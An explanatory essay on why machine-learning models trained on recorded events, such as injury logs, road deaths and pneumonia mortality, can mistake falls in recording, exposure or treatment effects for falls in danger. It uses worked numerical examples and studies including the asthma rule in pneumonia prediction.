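# How learned systems mistake fewer recorded events for less harm

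## What a system trained on records learns

Hospitals, insurers, police forces, child-protection agencies and labour inspectorates use machine learning to estimate where harm will happen next. Their engineers train a model on past cases, each with a record of whether the harm occurred, such as a death certificate, a report of abuse, an arrest or an insurance claim. The model has access only to these records, not to the harm itself. When fewer events are recorded, the retrained model usually gives lower estimates, whether or not anyone is safer. Ordinary changes can reduce the number of records while the harm stays the same or even increases.

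Suppose that 10,000 people work with packing machines in a company's warehouses. The company's injury log records 180 machine injuries one year and 90 the next. A labour inspectorate uses a model trained on such logs to decide which firms to visit. After the second year the company's score drops, and the inspectors go elsewhere. That may be the right decision if the machines have become safer. But the log would show the same drop if the company had moved half the workers to other jobs, or if enough injured workers had stopped telling their supervisors.

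The inspectorate's model is a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data (or, in other systems, to a reward signal), whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Each log entry is a *record*, a statement in a data set that an event happened. The injury itself is separate from the record and can occur without one. When engineers train a model to predict the entry, the entry is also the *label*. Because the inspectorate cares about injuries but has only entries, the entry also serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

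*Realised harm* is the harm that occurred in a period, logged or unlogged, measured here as the number of injuries. *Danger* is the probability of harm to a person who is exposed and unprotected, and *exposure* is how many people meet the danger and for how long. Blunting a blade lowers the danger. Putting a guard over it lowers realised harm but leaves the danger unchanged, so the injuries return if the guard is removed.

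### What training aims at

Supervised learning means fitting a model to examples whose answers are already recorded. Each example pairs a set of features, such as a worker's age, site, shift and machine, with a label, which is 1 if the log shows an injury for that worker in that year and 0 if it doesn't. The model uses the features to compute q, the probability that the label is 1. A loss function scores q against the label, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the average loss. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes log-loss as a frequent choice for neural networks. Log-loss equals −ln q when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − q) when it is 0.

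Let p be the share of workers with given features who have an entry in the log. The expected log loss for predicting q is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = p, where the expected loss is lowest. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome, as another example. Under either loss, the best possible model returns the probability of a record given the features. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that when labels are incomplete, a naive classifier estimates the probability that a case is labeled, while the analyst wants the probability that it is truly positive.

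Training on the warehouse log pushes a model toward the recorded injury rate and away from the true one. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 workers were injured in the first year (4%), but only 180 of those injuries were logged (1.8%). If no features distinguish the workers, a model that predicts 1.8% for everyone has an expected log-loss of 0.090, while one that predicts the true rate of 4% has a worse loss of 0.098. A bigger network or a longer log of the same kind only brings the model closer to 1.8%.

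Not every loss determines a probability in this way. Zero–one loss, which counts only wrong yes-or-no answers, is proper but not strictly proper, and a model that predicts "no entry" for all 10,000 workers is right 98.2% of the time. Real models also have limited data and flexibility, so they get close to the best answer but rarely reach it. Engineers often correct the probabilities afterwards by recalibration, which maps the model's outputs to observed frequencies. *V-ECE* (2026) defines the ideal correction as the average label among the cases that received the same output. Those labels are also records, so a perfectly recalibrated model still predicts 1.8%.

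That 1.8% reflects the company's guards, its supervision, its workers' willingness to speak up and the way its clerk codes injuries, so it may not hold under other practices. One well-known pneumonia model, for example, gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had treated them intensively. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram with arrows from past decisions to both the outcome people care about and its proxy. It lists five ways a label can differ from its target. Measurement error can arise anywhere, but the other four arise only where the decision affects the outcome, as it does when somebody installs a guard or grants a loan.

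The usual check on a model doesn't catch any of this. Engineers set aside part of the data, train the model on the rest, and test how well it predicts the part they set aside, which came from the same log. Guerdan and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the work into two steps. In the measurement step, someone chooses a stand-in for the target, and simply adopting a column of the data amounts to a "de facto measurement model". In the prediction step, a model learns to forecast that stand-in. Held-out data can test the forecast but not the choice of stand-in, because the target itself appears nowhere in the data set.

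The astronomer Arthur Eddington used a parable to illustrate a similar problem in the philosophy of physics. In a passage from *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*, an ichthyologist casts a net, examines the catch, and concludes that no sea-creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the net lets the small ones through, and the ichthyologist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". His rule will hold for every further catch, just as a model of the injury log will pass every test on more of the log. Eddington's net stands for the senses and the intellect, which nobody can replace, but people change reporting systems all the time, often without telling whoever counts the reports.

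The gaps in an injury log do not average out as the log grows. The standard statistical model of an imperfect label is the measurement-error model, in which an observation equals a true value plus an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to hand labelling and splits the error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies, and passing causes such as fatigue. Errors from passing causes tend to cancel when enough people label the same item. Missing injury reports cannot offset one another in this way because each one changes a 1 (injury) to a 0 (no injury), never the reverse, and a log ten times as long has about ten times as many.

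### The chain from exposure to record

Five quantities stand between the workers and the number in the log:

records = N × h × (1 − a) × s × c

N is the number of people exposed, and h is the danger. Care or precaution averts a fraction a of events, and the remaining 1 − a still happen. An event that happens is reported with probability s, and a reported event is filed under the tracked category with probability c. The *recording probability*, s × c, is the chance that an event that happens enters the data under that category.

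Two older fields each use half of this chain. In road safety, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (Nilsson, 2004) describes the state of the roads by exposure, risk and consequence, and Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* lists the same three factors as determining how many people are killed and injured. Exposure and risk correspond roughly to N and h, though a road-safety risk figure normally also includes some of the effect of protection. The chain above leaves out consequence, meaning severity, so it counts a crushed hand the same as a bruised one.

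*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) describes disease surveillance as a pyramid, with every infection at the base and the cases known to a national agency at the tip. In its illustration, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those with symptoms seek care, and the health system reports 55% of those who seek care. Together these rates give a recording probability of about 30%, so 1,000 reported cases imply about 3,300 infections. The people who never seek care correspond to a low s, and the later misdiagnoses, wrong codes and unsent notifications correspond to a low c. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* applies the same method to a real disease, calculating the count at each level of the pyramid by dividing the count at the level above by the probability that a case passes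 up to it.

Each factor in the formula is a fraction of what remains after the factors before it, so the product is exact as long as nobody has more than one injury in the year and the log holds no false entries. The factors can still depend on one another. Gibbons and colleagues note that people seek care more readily when symptoms are severe, and that the proportion of cases reported tends to rise in outbreak years, when doctors and patients are alert. Similarly, a safety guard that turns deep cuts into scratches would probably lower both the harm in a warehouse and its reporting rate.

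In the first year of the warehouse case, N is 10,000, h is 5%, a is 20%, s is 50% and c is 90%, which gives 400 injuries and 180 records. In the second year the log holds 90 records, and a change in any one of the five factors can explain the drop.

| What changed | N | h | a | s | c | Injuries | Records | Records per exposed worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, for comparison | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 400 | 180 | 1.8% |
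| Fewer people exposed | 5,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 200 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Less danger | 10,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 200 | 90 | 0.9% |
| More precaution | 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 200 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Less reporting | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 90% | 400 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Different filing | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 45% | 400 | 90 | 0.9% |

Injuries fell to 200 if exposure, danger or precaution changed, and stayed at 400 if reporting or filing changed. The danger fell in only one of the five rows. Any other combination of changes whose product is one half would also halve the records. For example, if the danger rose to 7.5% while the recording probability dropped from 45% to 15%, the company would have 600 injuries and, again, 90 records.

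The epidemiologists' correction can't distinguish the five rows if it uses the first year's recording probability. That probability was 45%, so each record represented about 2.2 injuries. Applying the same ratio to the 90 records gives an estimate of 200 injuries in every row. This estimate is correct for exposure, danger and precaution, but it is half the true figure for reporting and filing. To correct the count reliably, somebody would have to measure the recording probability again, using a source other than the log.

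The last column shows the rate an accurate model would learn if each row of its data stood for one worker at a packing machine. When exposure falls, this model predicts the same rate as before, because the workers who left the machines are no longer in the data. If the rows cover everyone on the payroll, including those who moved to other jobs, the rate halves to 0.9%, unless the features show who still works at a machine. The other four changes all produce a rate of 0.9% per worker, and a model trained on the second year's log will predict 0.9% for each of them with equal confidence.

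Recording also differs between people within a year, which can distort a model's ranking of cases as well as the level of its estimates. Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, where "unlabelled" covers both true negatives and positives that nobody marked. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the case where every true positive has the same chance of being labelled. The model's outputs are then too low by a constant factor, but the order of the cases is unchanged. An analyst who knows the factor can divide by it to recover the right probabilities.

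In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of uniform recording "seldom met in practice". For example, blocklists of malicious traffic lean towards well-known attacks, and doctors mostly diagnose well-understood diseases. In the general form they use, the probability of a record given the features equals the probability of the event given those features times a recording probability that may also depend on them. In the warehouse, suppose agency workers have a 6% chance of injury and report only 20% of their injuries because they fear losing shifts, while permanent staff have a 3% chance and report 60%. The log then has entries for 1.2% of the agency workers and 1.8% of the permanent staff. A model fitted to it ranks the permanent staff as the group at greater risk, although they get hurt half as often.

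### What a missing report proves

A proverb has it that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how far that is true. Take one small firm, and an inspector who gives a 20% chance to a serious injury having happened there this year. Write r for the chance that such an injury would have produced a record, and assume for the moment that nobody files false reports. The inspector finds no record. The probability of an injury is now

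0.2 × (1 − r) / [0.2 × (1 − r) + 0.8]

Suppose an inspector puts the chance that a firm had an injury at 20%, then finds no record of one. If 90% of injuries produce a record, the chance falls to 2.4%. If 50% do, it falls to 11.1%, and if 25% do, it falls only to 15.8%. If injuries are never recorded, it stays at 20%. The proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false whenever injuries have some chance of being recorded, though it is nearly right when that chance is small. False reports have little effect on these results. If 5% of the firms without an injury had one filed against them anyway, the 11.1% would become 11.6%.

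Philosophers have separately reached a similar condition. *The epistemology of absence based inference* starts from Sanford Goldberg's notion of epistemic coverage, or whether a source can be relied on to supply the relevant facts. Roughly, inferring that something didn't happen from a source's silence is reliable when, for most of the facts in question, the source would have provided evidence if and only if the fact obtained. An injury log that records each injury with a probability of 45% falls well short of this condition.

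In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past seldom have a high expectation of finding anything, yet they still argue from absence. Brewer thinks this is justified because the argument gives them a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. The arithmetic above is consistent with his view, since even a small r changes the probability slightly. His account also fits a fall in records, because a drop that is very weak evidence about injuries can still be a good reason to investigate how the warehouse reports them.

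Several quiet quarters are stronger evidence than one that nobody was injured only if the quarters are independent. Suppose an injury at the small firm has a 25% chance of coming to light each quarter, regardless of earlier quarters. Four quiet quarters then lower the inspector's estimate of the probability of an injury from 20% to about 7%. Suppose instead that 25% of injured workers would report at once and the rest never would, because they depend on the supervisor who would take the report. The first quiet quarter then lowers the estimate to 16%, and the next three leave it there. A long run of zeros in a data set could come from either situation.

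A training set doesn't record such gradations. It has a 0 for each worker without an entry, which treats the missing entry as proof that the worker wasn't hurt. Bekker and Davis describe the assumption that every unlabelled case is negative as the simplest and most naive one available. They give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient is free of, and diabetes often goes undiagnosed. In the first warehouse year, 9,820 workers have a 0, and 220 of them were hurt. If less reporting caused the second year's fall in recorded injuries, 9,910 workers have a 0 and 310 of them were hurt, so the second year's data has 90 more wrong labels even though it shows fewer injuries.

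All five explanations in the table predict exactly 90 records, so by Bayes' rule, finding 90 records favours none of them. An analyst who thought beforehand that a drop in reporting was three times as likely as a drop in danger should still think so. Changing those odds takes other evidence, such as a staff list, a maintenance file, or an interview with the workers. The same problem arises in single cases. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes learning with an unknown recording probability as an ill-defined problem, because a low chance of the event and a low chance of labelling can each explain why a case is unlabelled.

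### Three questions about a fall

Someone who sees the log drop from 180 entries to 90 may want to know whether less harm occurred, whether the danger fell, or whether harm moved into a form that nobody counts. The answers can differ, and which one matters depends on the decision being made.

A fund that pays for the treatment of injured workers needs to know the realised harm. It should budget for 200 injuries if exposure, danger or precaution changed, and for 400 if reporting or filing did. It does not need to know which of the first three changed to set this year's budget.

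The company's safety manager needs to know whether the danger itself fell, because she is thinking of cutting the supervisors who watch over the machines. If the danger fell to 2.5%, removing every precaution would lead to 250 injuries a year (10,000 × 2.5%). If the danger is still 5% and the precautions brought the toll down to 200, removing them would lead to 500 injuries, more than in the year before the improvement. A model fitted to the log would give the same 0.9% per worker in both cases. She needs to know what would happen without the supervisors, but the log covers only what happened while they were there.

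Harm is harder to detect when it moves elsewhere, because every figure about packing machines can still be correct. Suppose the company halved the danger from its machines by slowing them, and had people pack the remaining goods by hand. Machine injuries fall from 400 to 200, but 250 workers strain their backs, so total injuries rise to 450. The log has no heading for strained backs, and searching the company's files would not reveal them because nobody wrote them down. In the filing row of the table, by contrast, a clerk could still find the missing entries under other headings.

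Guerdan and colleagues recommend finding such gaps with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they take from Chouldechova and colleagues' work on child-welfare screening. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. A perfect forecaster of the injury log would have predicted all 90 entries, including the names. The inspectorate would still not know how many workers got hurt without reporting it, what would happen if the supervisors left, or how many people had strained their backs.

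## Fewer people exposed to the danger

When people stay away from a danger, injuries and deaths can fall even while the danger grows. In one well-documented example, child deaths on Britain's roads fell over decades in which traffic grew enormously.

### Child deaths on British roads

About 14,000 children died on British roads between 1927 and 1937, according to *Crossing the road in Britain 1931 1976* (2017). *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023), an article from the early 1990s that went online in 2023, reports that half as many children were dying each year at the time of writing as in 1923, despite a more than 25-fold increase in traffic. Between 1968 and 1987, the pedestrian death rate in England and Wales fell by 67% among children under five and by 39% among those aged 5 to 14.

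Hillman and Adams don't accept these figures as evidence of safer roads. In 1971, 80% of the English 7- and 8-year-olds in their surveys got to school without an adult. By 1990 only 9% did, mainly because parents feared traffic. On this account, the growing danger helped reduce the deaths because parents responded by keeping their children away from the road.

Shaw, Watson and colleagues repeated the surveys in 2010 and described their limits in *Children's independent mobility* (2013). The researchers had chosen five areas of England for a mix of city, suburb and countryside rather than at random, and they asked each child about a single day. The 1971 survey covered only 629 children. A drop of 71 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise, but the national figure could have been somewhat different.

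The 80% and the 9% are the shares of children who went to school alone, not the shares who walked. Among all the primary-school children surveyed, the share walking to school fell from 81% in 1971 to 63% in 1990, while the share going by car rose from 9% to 34%. Many children who no longer went alone must still have walked, but with an adult. A child who moves into a car is no longer exposed to the danger of walking, while a child who walks with a parent is still exposed but has more protection. Neither change makes the road safer for a child who crosses it alone.

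### How much of the fall exposure explains

In *Influence of changing travel patterns on child death rates from injury*, DiGuiseppi, Roberts and Li (1997) combined death certificates and censuses with national travel surveys to find out how much less children were walking. They found that between 1985 and 1992, child pedestrian deaths in England and Wales fell by 37% per head of population but by only 24% per mile walked.

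Deaths per child equal miles walked per child multiplied by deaths per mile. Deaths per child fell to 63% of their starting level and deaths per mile fell to 76%, so miles walked per child must have fallen to about 83% (0.63 ÷ 0.76). On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add, the drop in miles walked accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in pedestrian deaths per child. For cyclists, whose deaths fell by 38% per head and 20% per mile, the same calculation attributes slightly more than half of the fall per head to fewer miles cycled.

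The other three-fifths of the fall in pedestrian deaths came from a lower death rate per mile walked. Parents escorting their children could have helped lower that rate, so two-fifths is probably too low an estimate of the share due to parents keeping children out of danger. Better medicine, roads or driving could also have lowered it.

Medical care can explain some of the fall in child pedestrian deaths. Between 1968 and 1987, child pedestrian casualties in British police records fell by 49%, while deaths fell by 61%. Deaths per recorded casualty therefore fell by about a quarter, because doctors saved more of the injured or the injuries were less severe. Most of the fall in deaths would then be due to fewer collisions. But police records miss many injured child pedestrians, and if they missed a larger share in 1987 than in 1968, collisions fell by less than recorded casualties did.

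Broader trends are another reason not to attribute too much of the fall in pedestrian deaths to reduced exposure. DiGuiseppi and colleagues found that child deaths from injuries of all kinds fell by 34% in the same seven years, almost as much as pedestrian deaths. *Child Deaths Due to Injury in the Four UK Countries* reports that injury death rates fell by 50% to 70% between 1980 and 2010, and that deaths from other causes fell by similar amounts. Keeping a child off the street doesn't prevent most diseases, so other changes were also making childhood safer.

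Road engineering can have large local effects. *Child pedestrians*, from Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, cites an evaluation of 20 mph zones in which child pedestrian injuries fell from 1.24 to 0.37 a year in each area. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether children walked as much afterwards, though the zones did slow traffic. Lessons in crossing the road are a less likely explanation for the fall in deaths, because they were aimed mainly at schoolchildren and deaths fell most among children too young for school.

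The effect of driver behaviour is harder to isolate. Deaths of children travelling in cars fell by 42% per mile between 1985 and 1992. More careful driving could explain the fall, but stronger cars and wider use of seat belts could explain it equally well.

The differences between age groups support the explanation that children were less exposed to traffic. Better hospitals and brakes should have helped every age group, but deaths fell most among the youngest, and parents can keep a toddler away from traffic much more easily than a 13-year-old. In Manchester, the pedestrian injury rate among children aged 11 to 14 rose by 15% between 1969 and 1987.

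New Zealand provides a rough natural experiment. Child pedestrian deaths there rose along with traffic until the government restricted car use after the 1970s energy crisis. Traffic then stopped growing for seven years, and the death rate fell by 46%. If traffic had been the only influence, the rate should have levelled off. Something else was evidently reducing deaths, and the growth in traffic had masked its effect.

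Some campaigners claim more than Hillman and Adams's figures support. Playing Out's *Does ‘road safety’ need a rethink?* (2017), from a group that promotes street play, argues that roads are no safer than in the 1970s and "if anything, they are far more dangerous". The 24% fall in deaths per mile is evidence against this for 1985 to 1992, but it isn't conclusive, since some of those miles may have become safer only because an adult was with the child. Settling the question would require death rates for children walking alone in both periods.

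Exposure probably explains much less after 1992 than before. *Walking cycling and transport safety* reports that distance walked fell by 19% between 1985 and 2003, barely more than the 17% implied for the first seven years. Shaw and colleagues found that the share of primary-school children walking to school hardly changed between 1990 and 2010.

### When the mix of travellers changes

The total number of recorded events can fall even when no group has become safer. Suppose a town has 2,000 schoolchildren. Half walk alone and half go by car. A year later, most of the walkers have switched to cars, and the extra traffic has made walking more dangerous.

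| Year and way of travelling | Children | Injuries per 1,000 children | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, walking alone | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 1, by car | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1, all children | 2,000 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Year 2, walking alone | 200 | 15 | 3 |
| Year 2, by car | 1,800 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Year 2, all children | 2,000 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Injuries fall by 56% even though walking becomes 50% more dangerous. The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by the share of children in each, and the walkers' share has dropped from 50% to 10%. At that share, the rate for walking would have to reach 46 per 1,000, more than four times its original level, to bring the town's total back to 11.

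*Simpson's paradox* is a related pattern in which a trend holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. The town's figures are not quite an example, because the injury rate for car travel stays the same. If that rate rose to 1.2 per 1,000 in the second year, the injury rate would have risen in both groups, yet total injuries would still fall by more than half, from 11 to about 5.2.

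Suppose an app for parents estimates a child's yearly risk of road injury, using a model trained on the town's pooled counts. It knows each child's age and neighbourhood but not how the child travels. After the second year, its average estimate is 2.4 per 1,000. A mother who has always driven her son to school wants to know how his risk would change if he walked instead. The app gives her 2.4 for either choice, but the true figures are 1 by car and 15 on foot, so its estimate for walking is too low by a factor of about six.

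The trend would mislead her as well. The app's estimate was 5.5 the year before, so she would see the estimated risk fall by more than half just as walking became more dangerous. If this reassured enough parents that 1,000 children walked again, the town would have 16 injuries a year, more than it had at the start.

Including how each child travels as a feature in the model removes the worst of the error, but the estimate for walkers then rests on very little data. With three injuries among 200 walkers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3 to 43 per 1,000. With the first year's ten injuries among 1,000 walkers, it is about 5 to 18 per 1,000. An analyst who split both years of data correctly still couldn't be confident that walking had become more dangerous.

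The children who still walk may also differ from those who don't. *Walking cycling and transport safety* found that in 2003, children in families without a vehicle walked twice as far as those in families with two or more. RoSPA reports that child pedestrians from poorer households are five times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as those from richer ones. A casualty rate learned from children whose families have no car may not apply to a child whose family has just started leaving the car at home.

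### Rates per mile, trip and hour

The usual remedy is to divide injuries by some measure of exposure, but dividing by population isn't enough. Each year, New Zealand hospitals admitted 65.9 of every 100,000 three-year-olds and 68.9 of every 100,000 six-year-olds for pedestrian injuries. The rate for three-year-olds was probably lower because they spend less time near traffic, not because they cope with it better.

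Dividing deaths by traffic can be more misleading still. If child deaths halved while traffic grew 25-fold, deaths per unit of traffic fell by 98%. That fall doesn't show how much safer the roads became for children, because the denominator measures the source of the danger, not how many children are exposed to it. Extra traffic lowers the rate unless deaths rise in proportion, even when deaths stay low because frightened families keep their children indoors.

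Distance, trips and time measure exposure more closely, but they give different answers. *Walking cycling and transport safety* found nearly 30 times as many deaths per mile travelled among child pedestrians as among children in cars. If children walk at 3 miles an hour and cars average 24, an hour in a car covers eight times the distance, so the ratio per hour is below four. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) also found that, for men of all ages in England, deaths per million hours ranged only from 0.15 to 0.45 across walking, cycling and driving.

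The right rate depends on the choice someone faces. A parent deciding how a child should get to school needs the risk per trip, and since the distance is about the same however the child travels, the rate per mile is a good guide. For a child deciding how to spend a free afternoon, the rate per hour makes more sense. Neither rate accounts for playing in the street very well if the hours and miles come from a travel survey, because a child can play football in the road for an hour without making a trip.

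Such denominators are often proxies themselves. Mindell and colleagues had no direct measure of hours travelled, so they calculated them from travel survey distances and average speeds. A survey's coverage can also change. Britain's National Travel Survey stopped covering Scotland and Wales in 2013, so the RAC Foundation's *Child casualty mini report 2014* (2017) had to use English travel as an indication of how British children travelled.

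A rise in exposure can also hide an improvement. *Deaths of cyclists in London* found that the number of cyclists killed stayed constant from 1992 to 2006, while cycling on major roads nearly doubled. Deaths relative to cycling on those roads fell by 46%, although the 95% interval just includes no change. The cycling figures cover only major roads, so a shift of cyclists from back streets to main roads would look like growth in cycling.

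Studies may disagree about the direction of a trend because they use different denominators. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles* found a rising rate of such collisions in England, measured against distance and hours travelled, while earlier work in New York and California had suggested a decline. The American research divided by population instead, which the English paper gives as a possible reason for the difference.

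### Exposure in crash-prediction models

Engineers face the same choice when they decide what a crash model should predict. *From Street Views to Urban Science* (2025) uses a multimodal (image and text) language model to predict crash risk on Manhattan streets from street-level photographs. The model predicts a crash rate adjusted for motor traffic volume and road segment size, not a raw count.

Adjusting for traffic can reverse which of two streets looks more dangerous. For example, one street might have 12 crashes a year and 30,000 vehicles a day, while another of equal length has 6 crashes and 5,000 vehicles. By count, the first street is twice as bad. Per million passing vehicles, it has 1.1 crashes and the second has 3.3, so the second is three times as bad. A model trained on counts would learn to recognise busy streets. Training it on rates instead would help it learn what makes the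 quieter street hazardous.

Motor traffic is still the wrong denominator for measuring the risk to pedestrians. If people stop walking along a frightening road, crashes fall without a drop in motor traffic, so the adjusted rate falls too. Correcting for this would require pedestrian counts, which cities may not have for most streets.

Dividing crashes by traffic can mislead even when the counts are good, because crashes may not rise in proportion to traffic. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) includes vehicle and pedestrian flows as inputs to its model instead of dividing by them. More motor traffic raises the predicted risk, but the effect is much weaker at high volumes, when congestion sets in. If traffic on a street doubles and crashes rise by half, the rate per vehicle falls by a quarter, even though more people are getting hurt and nobody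 has improved the street.

The same problem arises when a model is tested against past crashes. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025) compares two models at more than 140 locations around the San Antonio River Walk in Texas. The baseline gave low scores to nearly half of the places where fatal crashes had happened, and the new model identified more of them. This is a fair test of whether a model can find known crash sites, but a crossing so dangerous that people have stopped using it may have no recorded deaths, and a model that rated it safe would do no worse on the test.

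## Treatment that hides the danger

Deaths can also be rare because doctors are treating a dangerous condition well. Good treatment prevents harm without making the condition itself less dangerous, so a model trained on treated patients can predict a low risk of death for people who would be in great danger without treatment. The best-known example comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

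In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems.

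One method in the project produced if-then rules that people could read. From one data set, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would expect the reverse, since both illnesses make breathing harder. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule described the data correctly, but a hospital that followed it would have sent patients with asthma home.

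The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could remove it by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, deleting the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthma patient as having died. They worried more about patterns they hadn't noticed. If hospitals also gave pregnant women with pneumonia especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

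The choice reduced accuracy somewhat, which Caruana and colleagues measure by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of deaths caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged, at each cutoff above which a patient counts as high-risk. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* describes varying the cutoff to draw this curve for the same admission decision. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's data sets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On another, the gap was about 0.02.

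### The same patients twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues went back to the data set with the smaller gap. It records 46 features for each of 14,199 adults, 10.86% of whom died. The patients stayed in 78 hospitals in 23 American states in 1987 and 1988, as Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) report in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*.

The new model was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has a graph for each feature, such as age or temperature, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score. Ten heat maps do the same for pairs of features. The points add up to the log-odds of death, which convert directly to a probability. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. Random forests and boosted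 trees are much harder to read, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate than the less readable ones.

This model also associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Its graphs showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) estimated the size of each effect from the same database. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%, a history of asthma lowers the estimate to 8.9%.

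### Evidence for the intensive-care explanation

Nobody tested the intensive-care explanation on these data. The 46 features that Cooper and colleagues list cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays. None describes treatment or shows who went to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state the explanation as a fact but give no figures for intensive-care admissions. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025), Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues say only that it is likely.

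Other explanations are possible. People with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Doctors may also have hospitalized them for milder pneumonia than they would other patients. In that case, because the database covers only hospitalized patients, the asthma patients in it would have been less ill than the others.

The additive model also includes the number of chronic diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases counted. Asthma therefore affects a patient's score through two graphs, and the asthma graph partly compares asthma with illnesses such as cancer and heart failure. That graph could show lower risk even if asthma made pneumonia somewhat more dangerous. This can't explain the original rule, which compared asthma patients with pneumonia patients in general.

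Sending the asthma patients home could kill many of them if intensive care had kept them alive, but would be much less risky if they had arrived with milder pneumonia. Cooper and colleagues didn't discuss asthma in these terms, but they wanted predictions of safe home treatment validated before use, preferably in randomized trials.

### Risk under current care

Suppose that the intensive-care explanation is correct, and that a hospital admits 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of them with asthma.

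| Patients | Care they received | Deaths with that care | Deaths if treated at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | Intensive care | 80 | 240 |
| 1,000 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 110 | 140 |

A model trained on these patients predicts an 8% risk of death for those with asthma and 11% for those without. Both figures will be right for next year's patients if the hospital treats them in the same way, so it could use them to forecast deaths, but it can't safely use them to decide whom to send home. Sending the asthma patients home because their predicted risk is lower would cause 160 extra deaths, compared with 30 if the hospital sent the others home.

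Such a model learns what van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care". To choose between hospital and home, a doctor would need to know the patient's risk in each place. Estimating the risk that would follow from a given action is called prediction under intervention, and it requires causal assumptions that ordinary training doesn't supply.

Testing the model on held-out patients would make matters worse. In the example, a model that ranks the patients without asthma as riskier has an AUC of 0.54. A model that ranks patients by their danger at home, with the asthma patients first, has an AUC of 0.46, which is worse than guessing. An engineer who chose the model with the higher AUC would end up sending home the asthma patients, who are in more danger there.

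The asthma patients are only the most visible case. Everyone in the pneumonia database was in hospital, so a model trained on it predicts how patients would fare in hospital. A healthy 25-year-old with mild pneumonia is probably at low risk both in hospital and at home, but this can't be confirmed from the database, which includes no patients treated at home.

A high risk under current care is also hard to act on, because the model doesn't estimate how the patient would do with more aggressive treatment, which might not help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an accurate model can harm patients once doctors act on its estimates.

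### Treatment in other clinical models

Developers can include a treatment in a model as a feature, restrict the data to people who did or didn't receive it, or ignore it. Van Geloven and colleagues found examples of misleading estimates from each approach.

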